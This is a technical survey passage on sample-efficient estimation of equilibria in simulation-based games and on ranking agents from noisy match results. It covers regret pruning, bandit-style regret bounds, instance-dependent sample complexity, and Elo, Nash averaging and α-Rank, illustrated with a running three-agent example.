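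Cousins and colleagues stop sampling a payoff once its error bound is at most the target ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every payoff in the finished table is within ε of its true value. The table is therefore a uniform approximation, and all the guarantees for regret, mixed equilibria and welfare apply to it.

The savings come from differences in variance. Let v(s) be the largest variance of any player's payoff at profile s, and let β be the factor by which the sample size grows between checks. Cousins and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ/3, the number of runs at s is at most

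1 + 2β ln(3KT/δ) · (5c/(2ε) + v(s)/ε²).

The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε runs at a profile with little noise, and on the order of 1/ε² only at noisy profiles. In some games, any method that produces a uniform approximation needs on the order of v(s) ln(K/δ)/ε² runs at each profile, even if it knows the variances. The algorithm therefore uses close to the fewest runs possible, apart from constants, the 1/ε term and the small correction for repeated checks.

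The formula's large constants make it a poor forecast for a small game. In the three-agent game with ε = 0.05 and checks every 10%, it allows 2,826 matches per pairing, but the schedule ends at 1,811.

To measure how the variances affect the number of queries, Cousins and colleagues generated four zero-sum games with 80 strategies per player and gave each a different distribution of noise. When most payoffs had little noise, with variances averaging about 5% of the maximum, the algorithm stopped sampling most profiles early and needed far fewer queries. When the variances averaged about 84% of the maximum, it kept sampling most profiles until near the end and saved far fewer queries.

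### Freezing payoffs that cannot matter

An analyst who only wants pure equilibria can also stop sampling some payoffs while their estimates are still inaccurate. If a player could clearly do better by switching strategies, the profile is not an equilibrium, and the exact size of the gain doesn't matter. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues turned this into a test in 2020. At each check, the analyst has an error bound of ε̂ on every payoff and stops sampling a player's payoff at a profile if the player's estimated regret there is more than 2ε̂. Errors in the two payoffs being compared can account for at most 2ε̂ of that regret, so the true regret must be positive.

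The analyst can't stop sampling every player's payoff at a profile just because it has been ruled out as an equilibrium. If one player fields A and the other fields B, the player with B would gain 0.12 by switching to C, so this profile is not an equilibrium. But A's payoff in the same match shows that fielding B against B is not an equilibrium either. Each match measures both payoffs, so the analyst has to keep playing A against B. The same is true of every pairing in the three-agent game, because the winner is always the best response to the loser, so the regret test does not reduce the number of matches.

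For mixed equilibria, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues use a stricter test that removes whole strategies. The analyst removes a strategy if another beats it by at least 2ε̂ against every remaining combination of opponents' strategies, and repeats this until no more can be removed. In Kiekintveld's table, M gives the column player at least 2 more than L in both rows, so the analyst can discard L by the time the error bound falls to 0.5. When the bound reaches 0.25, the analyst can also discard D and then M, which leaves only the equilibrium (U, R). None of the three agents is worse than another against every opponent, so this test would also remove none of them.

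Areyan Viqueira and colleagues tried the mixed test on congestion, zero-sum and random games. They calculated how many samples Hoeffding's inequality requires for an error of 0.125 on payoffs between −10 and 10, and gave the pruning algorithm four fresh batches of a quarter, half, one and two times that size. In two-player games with 30 strategies per player, it used about 40% fewer samples than equal sampling with Hoeffding's bound, and about half as many with a bound based on the sample variance. It also reached a smaller error. In zero-sum games with five strategies per player, it used 74% more samples than equal sampling with Hoeffding's bound, because there was little to prune and unpruned payoffs went through all four batches.

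They found no savings in Grab the Dollar, where two players choose when to grab a prize. Once one player has grabbed it, the other's exact timing doesn't affect the payoffs, so few strategies are clearly worse than others.

#### A gap in the guarantee

Areyan Viqueira and colleagues claimed that the regret test for pure equilibria preserves both halves of the containment theorem. That would mean the profiles with estimated regret up to 2ε include every true pure equilibrium and no profile with true regret above 4ε. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) gives a counterexample to the 4ε bound.

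In their example, one player chooses between strategies worth 2 and 1, the other player has no choice, and ε is 0.2. Suppose the first check has an error bound of 0.45 and gives estimates of 2.4 and 1.45. The estimated regret of the worse strategy is 0.95, which is more than twice the error bound, so the analyst freezes its estimated payoff at 1.45. At the next check, the estimate for the better strategy is 1.8, with an error of 0.2, and sampling ends. The worse strategy now has an estimated regret of 0.35 and goes on the list, but its true regret is 1, above the promised limit of 0.8.

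The original test still guarantees that any pure equilibrium of the true game has an estimated regret of at most 2ε, and that any exact pure equilibrium of the empirical game has a true regret of at most 2ε. The second guarantee is of limited use because the empirical game may have no exact pure equilibrium even when the true game has one.

Mishra and colleagues repaired the test by checking whether a frozen payoff could later look better than it is. They give each payoff its own error bound. Let g be a lower bound on the player's true regret:

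g = (estimate − error bound) for the best alternative − (estimate + error bound) for the current strategy.

The best alternative is the one that makes g largest. When sampling ends, the estimate for the player's true best response is at most ε too low, and the frozen estimate hasn't changed. The final estimated regret is therefore at least g + ε̂ − ε, where ε̂ is the frozen payoff's error bound. If the analyst freezes a payoff only when g is positive and this lower bound is above 2ε, the profile can't return to the list. In the example, g is 0.05 and the final estimated regret could be as low as 0.30, below the required 0.40, so sampling would continue.

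The repaired test helps when payoffs are far from the best response. When noise accounts for most of the samples needed and the variances are equal, Mishra and colleagues' sample-size bounds guarantee that the regret test will freeze a payoff before the accuracy test does only if the player's regret is more than about seven times ε. At ε = 0.05, this threshold is 0.35, but no profile of the three-agent game has a regret above 0.15.

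They tested the method on random zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player and true payoffs between −2 and 2. At the smallest error targets, combining the repaired regret test with the accuracy test used less than half as many queries as the accuracy test alone. The 2020 version, which uses one error bound for the whole table, used considerably more queries than the accuracy test. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving each payoff its own bound.

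These games suited regret pruning because their payoffs were independent, so a typical strategy earned about 1.9 less than the best response, eight times the smallest target of 0.24. The test is designed to find pure equilibria, and a zero-sum game of this size with independent payoffs has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of containing one.

#### Mixed equilibria

For mixed equilibria, Mishra and colleagues propose another version that freezes a payoff only when g is more than ε + ε̂. It saved over 40% of the queries at the smallest targets. They state that a mixed profile with an estimated regret of γ then has a true regret of at most 2ε + 1.5γ, but a small example contradicts the lemma behind this guarantee.

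Let ε be 0.02. When the column player chooses left, the row player earns 1 from the top row and 0.5 from the bottom. When the column player chooses right, the row player earns 0 from the top and 1 from the bottom. The column player earns 1 at top right and bottom left, and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the first check has an error bound of 0.4 and estimates the row player's payoffs in the left column as 1.4 for the top row and 0.1 for the bottom. Then g is 0.5, which is more than 0.42, and the analyst freezes the row player's bottom-left payoff at 0.1.

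Even if every other estimate is exactly right, the empirical equilibrium has the row player choosing each row half the time and the column player choosing left 53% of the time. Its estimated regret is zero, so its true regret should be at most 0.04, but it is about 0.105. The test treats the bottom row's payoff against left as unimportant because the row looks bad there. In a mixed equilibrium, however, the row player uses the bottom row because it does well against right, so the error in its payoff against left still affects the regret.

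An analyst who wants mixed equilibria can rely on the accuracy test alone, or use the faster test to find a candidate and then measure that candidate's regret with fresh samples.

### Choosing the next sample by its expected value

Pruning only determines when to stop sampling a payoff. In *Choosing Samples to Compute Heuristic-Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, Walsh, Parkes and Das (2004) instead alternate between solving the estimated game and choosing the profile whose next sample seems most useful.

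Their first rule calculates the expected value of information. The analyst computes an equilibrium of the current empirical game and measures its error by adding up what players could gain from every profitable deviation. For each profile, the analyst then simulates possible results of sampling it and calculates how much, on average, solving the updated game again would reduce the error compared with keeping the old equilibrium. The analyst takes the next sample from the profile with the largest expected reduction.

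In the earlier example, C won only 48% of its sampled matches against A, so both players field A in the estimated equilibrium. More matches between A and C would be useful because they could change that equilibrium. A would remain the best choice whatever the result between B and C, so sampling those matches would not help.

For this calculation, the analyst needs a reasonable probability distribution for each payoff. The analyst must also solve many simulated games before every sample, which Walsh and colleagues found too slow for large games. Their second rule keeps the old equilibrium fixed and chooses the profile whose sample should reduce that equilibrium's estimated error most. In their initial experiments, both rules reduced the error in the computed equilibrium faster than equal sampling, and the second required less computation than the first.

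Jordan and colleagues argued that the second rule can lead the analyst to sample the wrong profiles. If the analyst uses the same simulated results to update the game and to measure the error, the new equilibrium always has an error of zero. The second rule then selects the profile least likely to refute the old equilibrium, whereas the first selects the most likely one. In the example, the second rule would select matches between B and C, which can't change the regret of fielding A, and the analyst might never discover that C beats A.

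Jordan and colleagues' alternative, information-gain search, asks which pure profile has the lowest regret.

1. Use the samples so far to form a probability distribution for each expected payoff.
2. From these, estimate the probability that each profile has the lowest regret in the game.
3. For each profile, simulate the results of taking k more samples there, and calculate how much they would change those probabilities at the profiles one deviation away.
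4. Sample the profile with the largest expected change, and repeat.
5. At the end, return the profile most likely to have the lowest regret.

The method measures the change in step 3 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if a probability stays the same and grows the further it moves. It treats the payoffs of different profiles as independent, needs either a prior distribution or a few initial samples of every profile, and considers only pure profiles. In the three-agent game, it should settle on both players fielding A, with a regret of 0.02.

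Jordan and colleagues tested the method on a supply-chain game with five trading programs and 35 profiles. To avoid running the slow real game, they treated an existing table of estimated profits as the true game and added artificial noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 3.75 million in one experiment, similar to the real game's, and 10 million in the other. They ran each method 100 times with up to about 1,000 samples.

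Jordan and colleagues adapted the second rule of Walsh and colleagues to pure profiles and measured error by the largest gain from deviating instead of the sum of the gains. Information-gain search found profiles with lower regret than this adapted rule at both noise levels. Jordan and colleagues also tried minimum-regret-first search with exactly 30 samples of each profile it visited. This was worse than the other methods for most sample sizes when the noise was low, but about as good as information-gain search when the noise was high. The game had only 35 profiles, so 1,050 runs were enough to sample each one 30 times, which left little room for a more selective method to do better.

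Neither approach bounds the regret of the profile it returns, so an analyst who needs a bound has to measure that regret separately.

### Bounding the regret of one profile

*Bounding Regret in Empirical Games* (Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) treats measuring a profile's regret as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a decision maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns only about the option chosen. The analyst wants to know how much the best deviation would gain, whereas most bandit methods are designed to maximize total reward or identify the best option.

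Their algorithm, Super-Arm UCB, uses upper confidence bounds. Methods of this kind keep a confidence interval for each option and usually sample the option with the highest upper limit, since it might still be the best. When the options are deviations, the highest upper limit sets the upper bound on the regret, so sampling that deviation tightens the bound. A deviation whose whole interval is low needs no more samples. Jecmen and colleagues derived sample-size guarantees for their algorithm, and it performed better than several baselines in their experiments.

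In the three-agent game, suppose the analyst wants to confirm that fielding A against A has a regret of at most 0.05. The upper limits on B's and C's win rates against A must both be at most 0.55. If the observed win rates equal the true ones, and the analyst allows a 5% chance of error across both deviations, Hoeffding's inequality requires 82 matches for B and 2,050 for C. Playing only the matches each deviation needs takes 2,132 in total, compared with 4,100 if both get the same number. These totals don't include any correction for repeated checks.

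Sampling is more complicated for a mixed profile because each deviation's payoff is an average over the opponents' possible choices. The analyst has to divide the samples for each deviation among several pure profiles, and one run may help estimate the payoffs of more than one deviation.

### When adapting does not pay

With a small budget, the intervals may stay too wide for any test to stop sampling a payoff early. After 100 matches per pairing, Hoeffding's intervals for the three-agent game extend 0.155 either side of the observed win rates, even without a correction for repeated checks. The largest margin is only 0.10, so the analyst probably can't settle any pairing and could just as well have split the 300 matches equally. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues saw the same effect when they relaxed the error target from 0.125 to 1. With Hoeffding's bound, pruning then took 41% more samples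 than equal sampling, even in zero-sum games with 30 strategies per player.

If all the payoffs have the same variance, the accuracy test freezes them at about the same time, so the repeated checks add runs without saving any. Cousins and colleagues found that their algorithm then needs more simulator runs and more random conditions than equal sampling. The variances don't have to differ much for the algorithm to match equal sampling, since it needed about as many runs when most variances were fairly close to the maximum but not identical. The three pairings in the running example have variances of 0.240, 0.248 and 0.250, so an analyst who wants every win rate to the same accuracy would do better to fix the number of matches in advance.

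Near-ties cause the opposite problem, because an adaptive method can use almost all its matches on one of them. If C beat A only 50.1% of the time, establishing which is stronger in that pairing would take about 2.4 million matches even with the margin known in advance, and with an exact tie the sampling might never end. Yet the regret of fielding A would be only 0.001. To avoid this, the analyst can choose a tolerance beforehand and stop sampling a pairing when its interval either excludes 50% or extends less than, say, one percentage point on either side of the observed win rate. Pairings that stop for the second reason remain undecided and should be reported as ties to within two percentage points.

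## Why some games need fewer samples than others

Showing that C beats A takes about 25 times as many matches as showing that A beats B, because A's margin over B is five times C's margin over A. Worst-case bounds ignore such differences and give one number of samples that is enough for every game of a given size. The number from Hoeffding's inequality, for example, grows as 1/ε². An instance-dependent bound gives each game its own number, calculated from the true payoffs. The analyst doesn't know those payoffs, so can't use the bound to set the sample size in advance, but the bound predicts how early a well-designed algorithm can stop.

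The simplest bounds of this kind come from best-arm identification, the bandit problem of finding the option with the highest average. Ruling out an option whose average is Δ below the best takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. If three options have averages of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.40, ruling out the second takes on the order of 2,500 samples and the third about 70. A decision maker who can accept a loss of r never needs more than about 1/r² samples for any option.

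Games don't fit this pattern directly, because all the strategies a player uses at a mixed equilibrium earn the same expected payoff, which leaves no gap to detect. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) works out what replaces the gap when two players have two strategies each.

### Value and equilibrium in two-by-two games

Write the row player's payoffs as [a, b; c, d], with the top row first. The column player's payoffs are the negatives of these. If a and d are both larger than b and c, or both smaller, the game has no pure equilibrium and exactly one mixed one. Two quantities describe it:

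D = a − b − c + d

Δ = the smallest of |a − b|, |a − c|, |d − b| and |d − c|

In equilibrium, the row player plays top with probability (d − c)/D and the column player plays left with probability (d − b)/D. The row player then earns the value of the game, v = (ad − bc)/D.

An analyst might want a pair of strategies whose true payoff is within r of the game's value v, or might want an r-Nash equilibrium. The payoff of every r-Nash equilibrium is within r of v, because either player could secure v by switching to an exact equilibrium strategy, and no switch gains more than r.

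A payoff near the game's value, however, does not guarantee low regret. In the game [1, 0; 0, 1], the row player wins 1 if the choices match, and the value is 0.5. If the row player always plays top and the column player mixes equally, the payoff is also 0.5. But the column player could reduce it to zero by always playing right, so the pair has a regret of 0.5.

### Why the errors cancel

Suppose the row player's probability of playing top is off by s and the column player's probability of playing left is off by t. The row player's payoff is then

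v + D·s·t.

The payoff has no term in s or t alone because, at a mixed equilibrium, neither player can change the payoff by changing only their own strategy. Payoff errors of size ε shift each player's probabilities by about ε/|D|, which moves the payoff by about ε²/|D|. Since ε is about 1/√m after m samples, the payoff's distance from the game's value falls as 1/m, and getting within r of the value takes on the order of 1/(r|D|) samples. For the game [1, 0; 0, 1], that is 1/(2r) instead of 1/r².

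Regret has no such cancellation. If the column player's probability is off by t, the two rows differ in payoff by |D·t|, which is about ε. Even if the row player's own strategy is exactly right, the row player can gain that difference on any weight moved from the worse row to the better one.

The table shows both effects in [1, 0; 0, 1] when the analyst underestimates the top-left payoff and overestimates the bottom-right payoff by the same amount.

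| Relative number of samples | Error in the two payoffs | Estimated weights on top and left | Distance from the value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.0008 | 0.0208 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.00005 | 0.0051 |

Quadrupling the samples divides the distance from the value by four but only halves the regret.

The cancellation doesn't help an analyst who wants to report the value v itself. If all four payoffs are overestimated by 0.04, the estimated strategies are exactly right and earn 0.5, but the estimated value is 0.54. Estimating v to within r still takes on the order of 1/r² samples.

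### The bounds and the algorithms that match them

Each player has a less likely strategy in equilibrium. Let w be the larger of these two probabilities, so w is at most 0.5. Maiti and colleagues proved that, apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed to get within r of the value is

min{1/r², max{1/Δ², 1/(r|D|)}},

and the number needed to find an r-Nash equilibrium is, in an equivalent form,

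min{1/r², max{1/Δ², w²/r²}}.

The worst-case number of samples, 1/r², is always enough. Learning whether the equilibrium is pure or mixed takes 1/Δ² samples. The table gives the values of the formulas for three games at r = 0.01, where the worst-case number is 10,000.

| Game | Δ | D | w | Within r of the value | r-Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0; 0, 1] | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 50 | 2,500 |
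| [1.1, 1; 0, 1.1] | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 100 | 100 |
| [0.505, 0.5; 0, 1] | 0.005 | 1.005 | 0.50 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the second game, both players almost always use one strategy, so errors in the weights reduce their payoffs only slightly. For any fixed game with a mixed equilibrium, however, w doesn't shrink as r does, and the number of samples needed to find an r-Nash equilibrium eventually grows as 1/r² again.

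The lower bound for the value uses three tables that are hard to tell apart. The first is the true table, the second adds a small amount h to a and subtracts it from d, and the third does the opposite. D stays the same, but both players' equilibrium probabilities move by k = h/|D|, down in one altered table and up in the other. A strategy pair that is off by s and t in the true game misses the value in the three tables by |D| times |st|, |(s + k)(t + k)| and |(s − k)(t − k)|, respectively. The products (s + k)(t + k) and (s − k)(t − k) add up to 2st + 2k², so if |st| is less than k²/2, at least one of them is at least k²/2. Every pair therefore misses the value in some table by at least |D|k²/2, or h²/(2|D|). Setting h² = 3r|D| makes this bound 1.5r. Telling apart payoffs that differ by h then takes on the order of 1/h² = 1/(3r|D|) samples.

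The proof needs more than two tables because, with only two, an analyst could combine the row player's equilibrium strategy from one with the column player's from the other, and this pair would earn exactly the value in both.

For the r-Nash bound, the altered tables raise one row by h and lower the other by h. This changes the column player's equilibrium mixture but not the row player's. If the same strategy profile is used for every table, some player can gain on the order of wh by deviating in at least one of them. Keeping that gain below r requires telling apart payoffs that differ by about r/w.

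The matching algorithm for the value works as follows.

1. Sample all four cells equally until the smallest estimated gap is at least ten times the current error bound. Every comparison within a row or column is then correct with high probability.
2. If the estimated game has a pure equilibrium, return it.
3. Otherwise, estimate D, take on the order of 1/(r|D|) more samples of each cell, with a logarithmic factor, and return the equilibrium of the estimated game.
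4. If the worst-case number comes first, stop there and return the estimated equilibrium.

The r-Nash version takes about w²/r² samples in step 3 and deliberately changes two of the estimated payoffs before solving the game. Some error in the column player's mixture is unavoidable, but the analyst can choose its direction. The changes direct the error so that the row player's better row is the one they already play most. Switching entirely to that row then gains only on the small weight that was on the other row. The changes do the same for the column player. The algorithm uses this method only when the estimated w is below 1/8, and otherwise takes the worst-case number of samples.

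Both algorithms sample every cell equally, and the lower bounds also apply to algorithms that choose cells adaptively. So in a two-by-two game, almost all of the possible saving comes from knowing when to stop sampling.

The constants in the formula are large. For the game [1, 0; 0, 1], with a 5% chance of failure and noise with a standard deviation of about 1, the value algorithm stops after about 79,000 samples per cell at r = 0.01 if the estimates equal the true payoffs. The worst case is 461,000, so the algorithm saves a factor of about six, while the formula without constants suggests 200. The factor is about 49 at r = 0.001, and there is no saving at r = 0.1.

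### When the analyst must find the support first

With more than two rows, the analyst has to learn which rows the equilibrium uses. Suppose the row player in [1, 0; 0, 1] gets a third row, [0.3, 0.6]. This row earns 0.45 against the column player's equal mixture, 0.05 less than the other rows, so the equilibrium stays the same. Maiti and colleagues define a support gap by scaling this shortfall down when the unused row's payoffs vary a lot between columns, which gives about 0.043 here.

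They proved that, in three-by-two games and for small enough r, even getting within r of the value takes on the order of one over the square of the support gap, or about 530 samples in this example. At r = 0.003, estimating the weights takes only about 170. Most of the samples are needed to establish that a row the players never use is slightly worse than the rows they do use.

Their algorithm for games with n rows and two columns discards rows that are clearly worse than another row in both columns, then keeps sampling until the estimated support gap is at least four times the error bound. It can then run the algorithms above on the remaining two-by-two game. If it reaches the worst-case number of samples before the gap is that large, it returns the estimated equilibrium, which is an r-Nash equilibrium with high probability.

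For larger tables, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, find the support by solving the estimated game repeatedly. They remove one row at a time and leave it out if the estimated value does not change, then treat the columns in a similar way. The number of samples needed for each cell grows as 1/G², where G is the smallest nonzero change in value that removing strategies can cause, with a further term that is large when the equations for the equilibrium weights are nearly redundant.

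In the three-agent game, a player who never fields B can still guarantee a payoff of 0.494 instead of 0.500, so G is about 0.006. Ignoring constant factors, learning whether to include B takes about 1/G², or 29,000, samples, even though B adds so little. An analyst who can tolerate a regret of 0.02 would do better to aim for that directly, since 1/r² is only 2,500.

After finding the support, Jiang and Zhang's method repeatedly solves the game as new samples arrive, correcting for earlier errors. The number of samples needed for its output to have a bias of at most r grows roughly as 1/r. This is consistent with the 1/r² bound for equilibria because bias describes the average output over many runs, where errors in opposite directions cancel. A single run can be much further off, and Jiang and Zhang note that a high-probability guarantee would require several runs.

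Exact ties remove the saving in samples. The game [0.5, 0.5; 0, 1], for example, has value 0.5. If the left column's true payoffs were h higher and the right column's h lower, the equilibrium would be mixed and the value would still be 0.5. With the signs reversed, the column player would always play left and the value would be 0.5 − h. Confusing these cases leads to a loss on the order of h, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/h² samples. Maiti and colleagues proved that such games require on the order of 1/r² samples just to get within r of the value, so no algorithm can do much better than sampling every cell equally.

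### Pure equilibria

Pure equilibria are closer to best-arm identification because the equilibrium strategies are strictly better than the alternatives when there are no ties. As with exact queries, confirming one involves only the other cells in its own row and column. The relevant quantity is

H = the sum of 1/gap² over those cells,

where each gap is the difference between that cell's payoff and the equilibrium payoff. Zhou and co-authors had shown in 2017 that any algorithm needs on the order of H log(1/δ) samples. Their own algorithm could need far more, because its cost also grew with the total number of cells. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, matched the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors.

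Suppose A's true win rate against C is 52%. Then it is a pure equilibrium for both players to field A, with gaps of 0.10 for B and 0.02 for C. The inverse squared gaps in the column sum to 100 + 2,500 = 2,600, and those in the row sum to the same. Each match fills in two cells, so the number of matches required is on the order of 2,600. B's matches against C don't enter the formula.

The MidSearch algorithm adapts the elimination method for exact queries, which repeatedly picks a column and discards the half of the rows that do worst in it, then does the same with rows and columns swapped. To choose a column, MidSearch samples a few random cells in each one and estimates a value between that column's median and upper quartile, rather than comparing the columns' highest entries as the exact method does. It picks the column with the lowest estimate and samples all of that column's remaining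 cells more carefully before discarding any rows.

Rough estimates are enough while many rows remain, because most cells in the equilibrium's column must be well below the equilibrium payoff, or H would be larger. The estimates become more accurate as the table shrinks. MidSearch needs a guess at the typical gap, so the full procedure starts with a large guess, checks the resulting cell against its row and column, and halves the guess until a cell passes.

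Maiti and colleagues tested MidSearch on games in which one strategy was nearly as good as the best and looked better on average across all opponents. With 32 strategies per player and a budget of 50 times their estimate of H, sampling every cell equally found the equilibrium in only 99 of 300 trials. MidSearch was still almost always right with 1,024 strategies per player. These tests used a more aggressive procedure for picking a column than the version with the proof, so the results don't measure that version's performance. Neither version helps in the actual three-agent game, which has no pure equilibrium.

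### Earning well while learning

An analyst with a simulator can run bad strategies thousands of times and pay only for the computing. A firm that learns by setting real prices loses money on every bad price, so it cares about its total loss over T rounds of play. One measure of this loss is Nash regret, which is T times the value of the game minus what the player earned. Nash regret differs from the regret of a profile.

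The two problems depend differently on the gap. An option that is worse by 0.02 takes on the order of 2,500 samples to rule out, but each of those samples loses only 0.02, for a total of about 50. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, study this trade-off in games with a pure equilibrium, where one learner controls both players and sees only the noisy payoff of the cell played. Their simplest method plays every cell k times and then commits to the pure equilibrium of the estimated game. When there are only two cells to choose between, with a gap of Δ and noise of standard deviation σ, the total loss is at most

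kΔ + TΔ exp(−kΔ²/(16σ²)).

The first term is the loss from exploring, and the second is the loss from possibly committing to the wrong cell. The best k is (16σ²/Δ²) ln(Δ²T/(16σ²)), which grows with T because a wrong commitment lasts longer. Choosing this k requires knowing the gap Δ. The elimination methods work without it and have a loss of order log(TΔ²)/Δ.

Mixed equilibria are harder when the opponent is trying to win. In the formula v + D·s·t, the errors cancel only if both s and t are small, but an opponent can make t as large as they like. A player who solves the estimated game in every round has an s of about 1/√m after m rounds, so a hostile opponent can gain about 1/√m in each round, or about √T over T rounds. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) proves that this strategy can't avoid a loss of order √T, even in two-by-two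 games with large gaps where the player sees a noisy copy of the whole table after every round.

Standard learning algorithms that use only each row's past payoffs have the same problem. In the game [0.75, 0.25; 0, 1], the row player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.5 by playing the top row two thirds of the time. If the column player mixes equally, both rows earn 0.5 on average, and such an algorithm plays them about equally often. If the column player then raises the probability of left by 1/(100√T), the row player earns √T/400 less in total than the guaranteed amount, and T rounds are too few to detect the change.

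Maiti and colleagues reduced the Nash regret to the order of (log T)² for a fixed game. Their algorithm first finds the support, then stays within a small region around the estimated equilibrium and takes a tiny step after each of the opponent's moves. These steps reduce any error in the strategy that the opponent exploits, and if the opponent exploits none, the player earns at least about the value of the game. The result covers games of any size when the player sees the whole noisy table, but only two-by-two games when the player sees one payoff per round. The bound can grow exponentially with the size of the support, although they saw no such growth in experiments with supports of up to 100 strategies.

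A low Nash regret doesn't mean a player has found an equilibrium. As Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis point out, Nash regret can even be negative if the opponent plays badly. In [1, 0; 0, 1], a row player who always plays top against an equal mixture has zero Nash regret forever, though the column player could gain 0.5 by switching. The (log T)² bound therefore doesn't give an analyst a way to find an r-Nash equilibrium with fewer samples.

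The cumulative duality gap does give such a guarantee. It adds up, over all rounds, what both players could have gained by deviating. If the total is R after T rounds, the players' average strategies have a combined regret of at most R/T. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) bounds this total for a simple method in which one learner controls both players. In each round, the learner draws a random payoff table that reflects the current uncertainty, plays its equilibrium and observes one noisy payoff.

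For any game with a unique equilibrium, the expected total regret grows no faster than log T if the equilibrium is pure and √T if it is mixed. Abe and colleagues also calculate the exact long-run constant for mixed equilibria. For [1, 0; 0, 1] with noise of standard deviation 1, it is about 4.5, so the average strategies should have a combined regret below 0.01 after roughly 200,000 rounds. Reducing the regret to 0.001 would take 100 times as many rounds, in line with the 1/r² bound for equilibria.

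This guarantee requires the learner to control both players. O'Donoghue and co-authors showed in 2021 that a learner using the same kind of random sampling can lose an amount proportional to T against an opponent who avoids the cells the learner needs to see.

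## Ranking agents from sampled results

People who run tournaments between agents usually want a ranking, and they have to choose a ranking rule before they consider noise. In the three-agent game, ranking by average win rate against the other two agents puts A first with 54%, followed by C with 48.5% and B with 47.5%. Nash averaging and α-Rank, two rules designed for games with cycles, both give a three-way tie. The table compares the rules on the true win rates and on the flipped game, in which C wins only 48% of its matches against A.

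| Ranking rule | True game | Flipped game |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| Elo | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| Nash averaging | three-way tie | A, C, B |
| α-Rank, infinite selection strength | three-way tie | A, then B and C tied |

### Elo

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each agent i a single rating r_i and predicts that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

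After each match, rating points move from the loser to the winner in proportion to how surprising the result was. An analyst with a finished set of matches can instead estimate all the ratings at once by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with maximum likelihood.

Balduzzi and colleagues showed that when all pairs have played equally often, the best-fitting ratings predict the correct total number of wins for each agent. The ratings therefore rank agents in the same order as their average win rates. Ratings on a single scale cannot represent a cycle like the one in the three-agent game, where A gets about +19 points, C −7 and B −12. These ratings predict that A beats C 54% of the time and that C beats B 51% of the time, so the predicted winner is wrong in two of the three pairings.

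The same thing happened when Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight real Go programs. The ratings gave the policy-network version of AlphaGo a 59% chance of beating the value-network version, but it won 30% of the time. The researchers also proposed multidimensional Elo, which adds a short vector to each rating to capture cycles. With two extra numbers per program, this method predicted a 28% chance for the same pairing.

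Elo ratings also depend on who plays whom. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that different rules for choosing pairs can lead to different rankings even with unlimited data. Suppose an analyst of the three-agent game stops each pairing once its winner is clear, and so plays about 540 matches between A and B, 2,100 between B and C and 13,000 between C and A. If the observed win rates equal the true ones, the fitted ratings put B first, C second and A last, the reverse of the order from a balanced schedule. A comes last because nearly all its matches are against C, which narrowly beats it, rather than B, which it beats easily. The remedy is to choose the target in advance, such as the scores that fit best when every pair counts equally, and to reweight the matches to fit that target.

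Even with a balanced schedule, the ratings depend on which agents enter. If the tournament includes three copies of C, B's average win rate rises to 51.25% and A's falls to 51%, so B ranks first even though it has not improved.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings. The analyst replaces each win rate p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and treats the resulting table as a zero-sum game in which two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents. If the game has several equilibria, the analyst uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly across agents. An agent's rating is its expected log-odds of winning against that equilibrium mixture.

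In the three-agent game, the mixture puts about 0.292 of its weight on A, 0.117 on B and 0.591 on C, close to the equilibrium weights for the win rates themselves. All three agents do equally well against it, so each has a rating of zero. If extra copies of C are added, they share C's weight and the ratings stay the same.

Like the equilibrium weights, these ratings can jump when a payoff changes slightly. When C's win rate against A falls below 50%, B's rating drops at once from 0 to −0.41, which is B's log-odds against A. Balduzzi and colleagues proved only a weaker kind of continuity, that if every log-odds estimate is within ε of the truth, no opponent has an expected advantage of more than ε over the estimated mixture.

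They also used the method to compare 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with one imaginary player choosing the agents and the other choosing the games hardest for them. The human tied for first with the best programs, although programs had appeared to surpass humans on this benchmark. They attributed this earlier impression to the benchmark containing too many games that suited the programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may assess agents on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and that users cannot give important tasks more weight.

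According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, an older idea from voting theory, extended to arbitrary two-player zero-sum payoffs. Later equilibrium-based ratings cover games with more players and payoffs that are not zero-sum, but adding copies of an agent can change these ratings.

### α-Rank

*α-Rank* derives its ranking from a model of evolution. Imagine a population of m individuals who all use agent σ until one of them switches to agent τ. The newcomer's strategy either spreads to everybody or dies out. If x is the newcomer's payoff advantage, the population moves from σ to τ with probability

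η (1 − exp(−αx)) / (1 − exp(−αmx)),

or η/m if x is zero. Here η is one divided by the number of possible switches, and α is the selection strength, which controls how much a payoff advantage matters. With a single population, x is τ's payoff against σ minus σ's payoff against τ. For a switch from A to C, it is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04.

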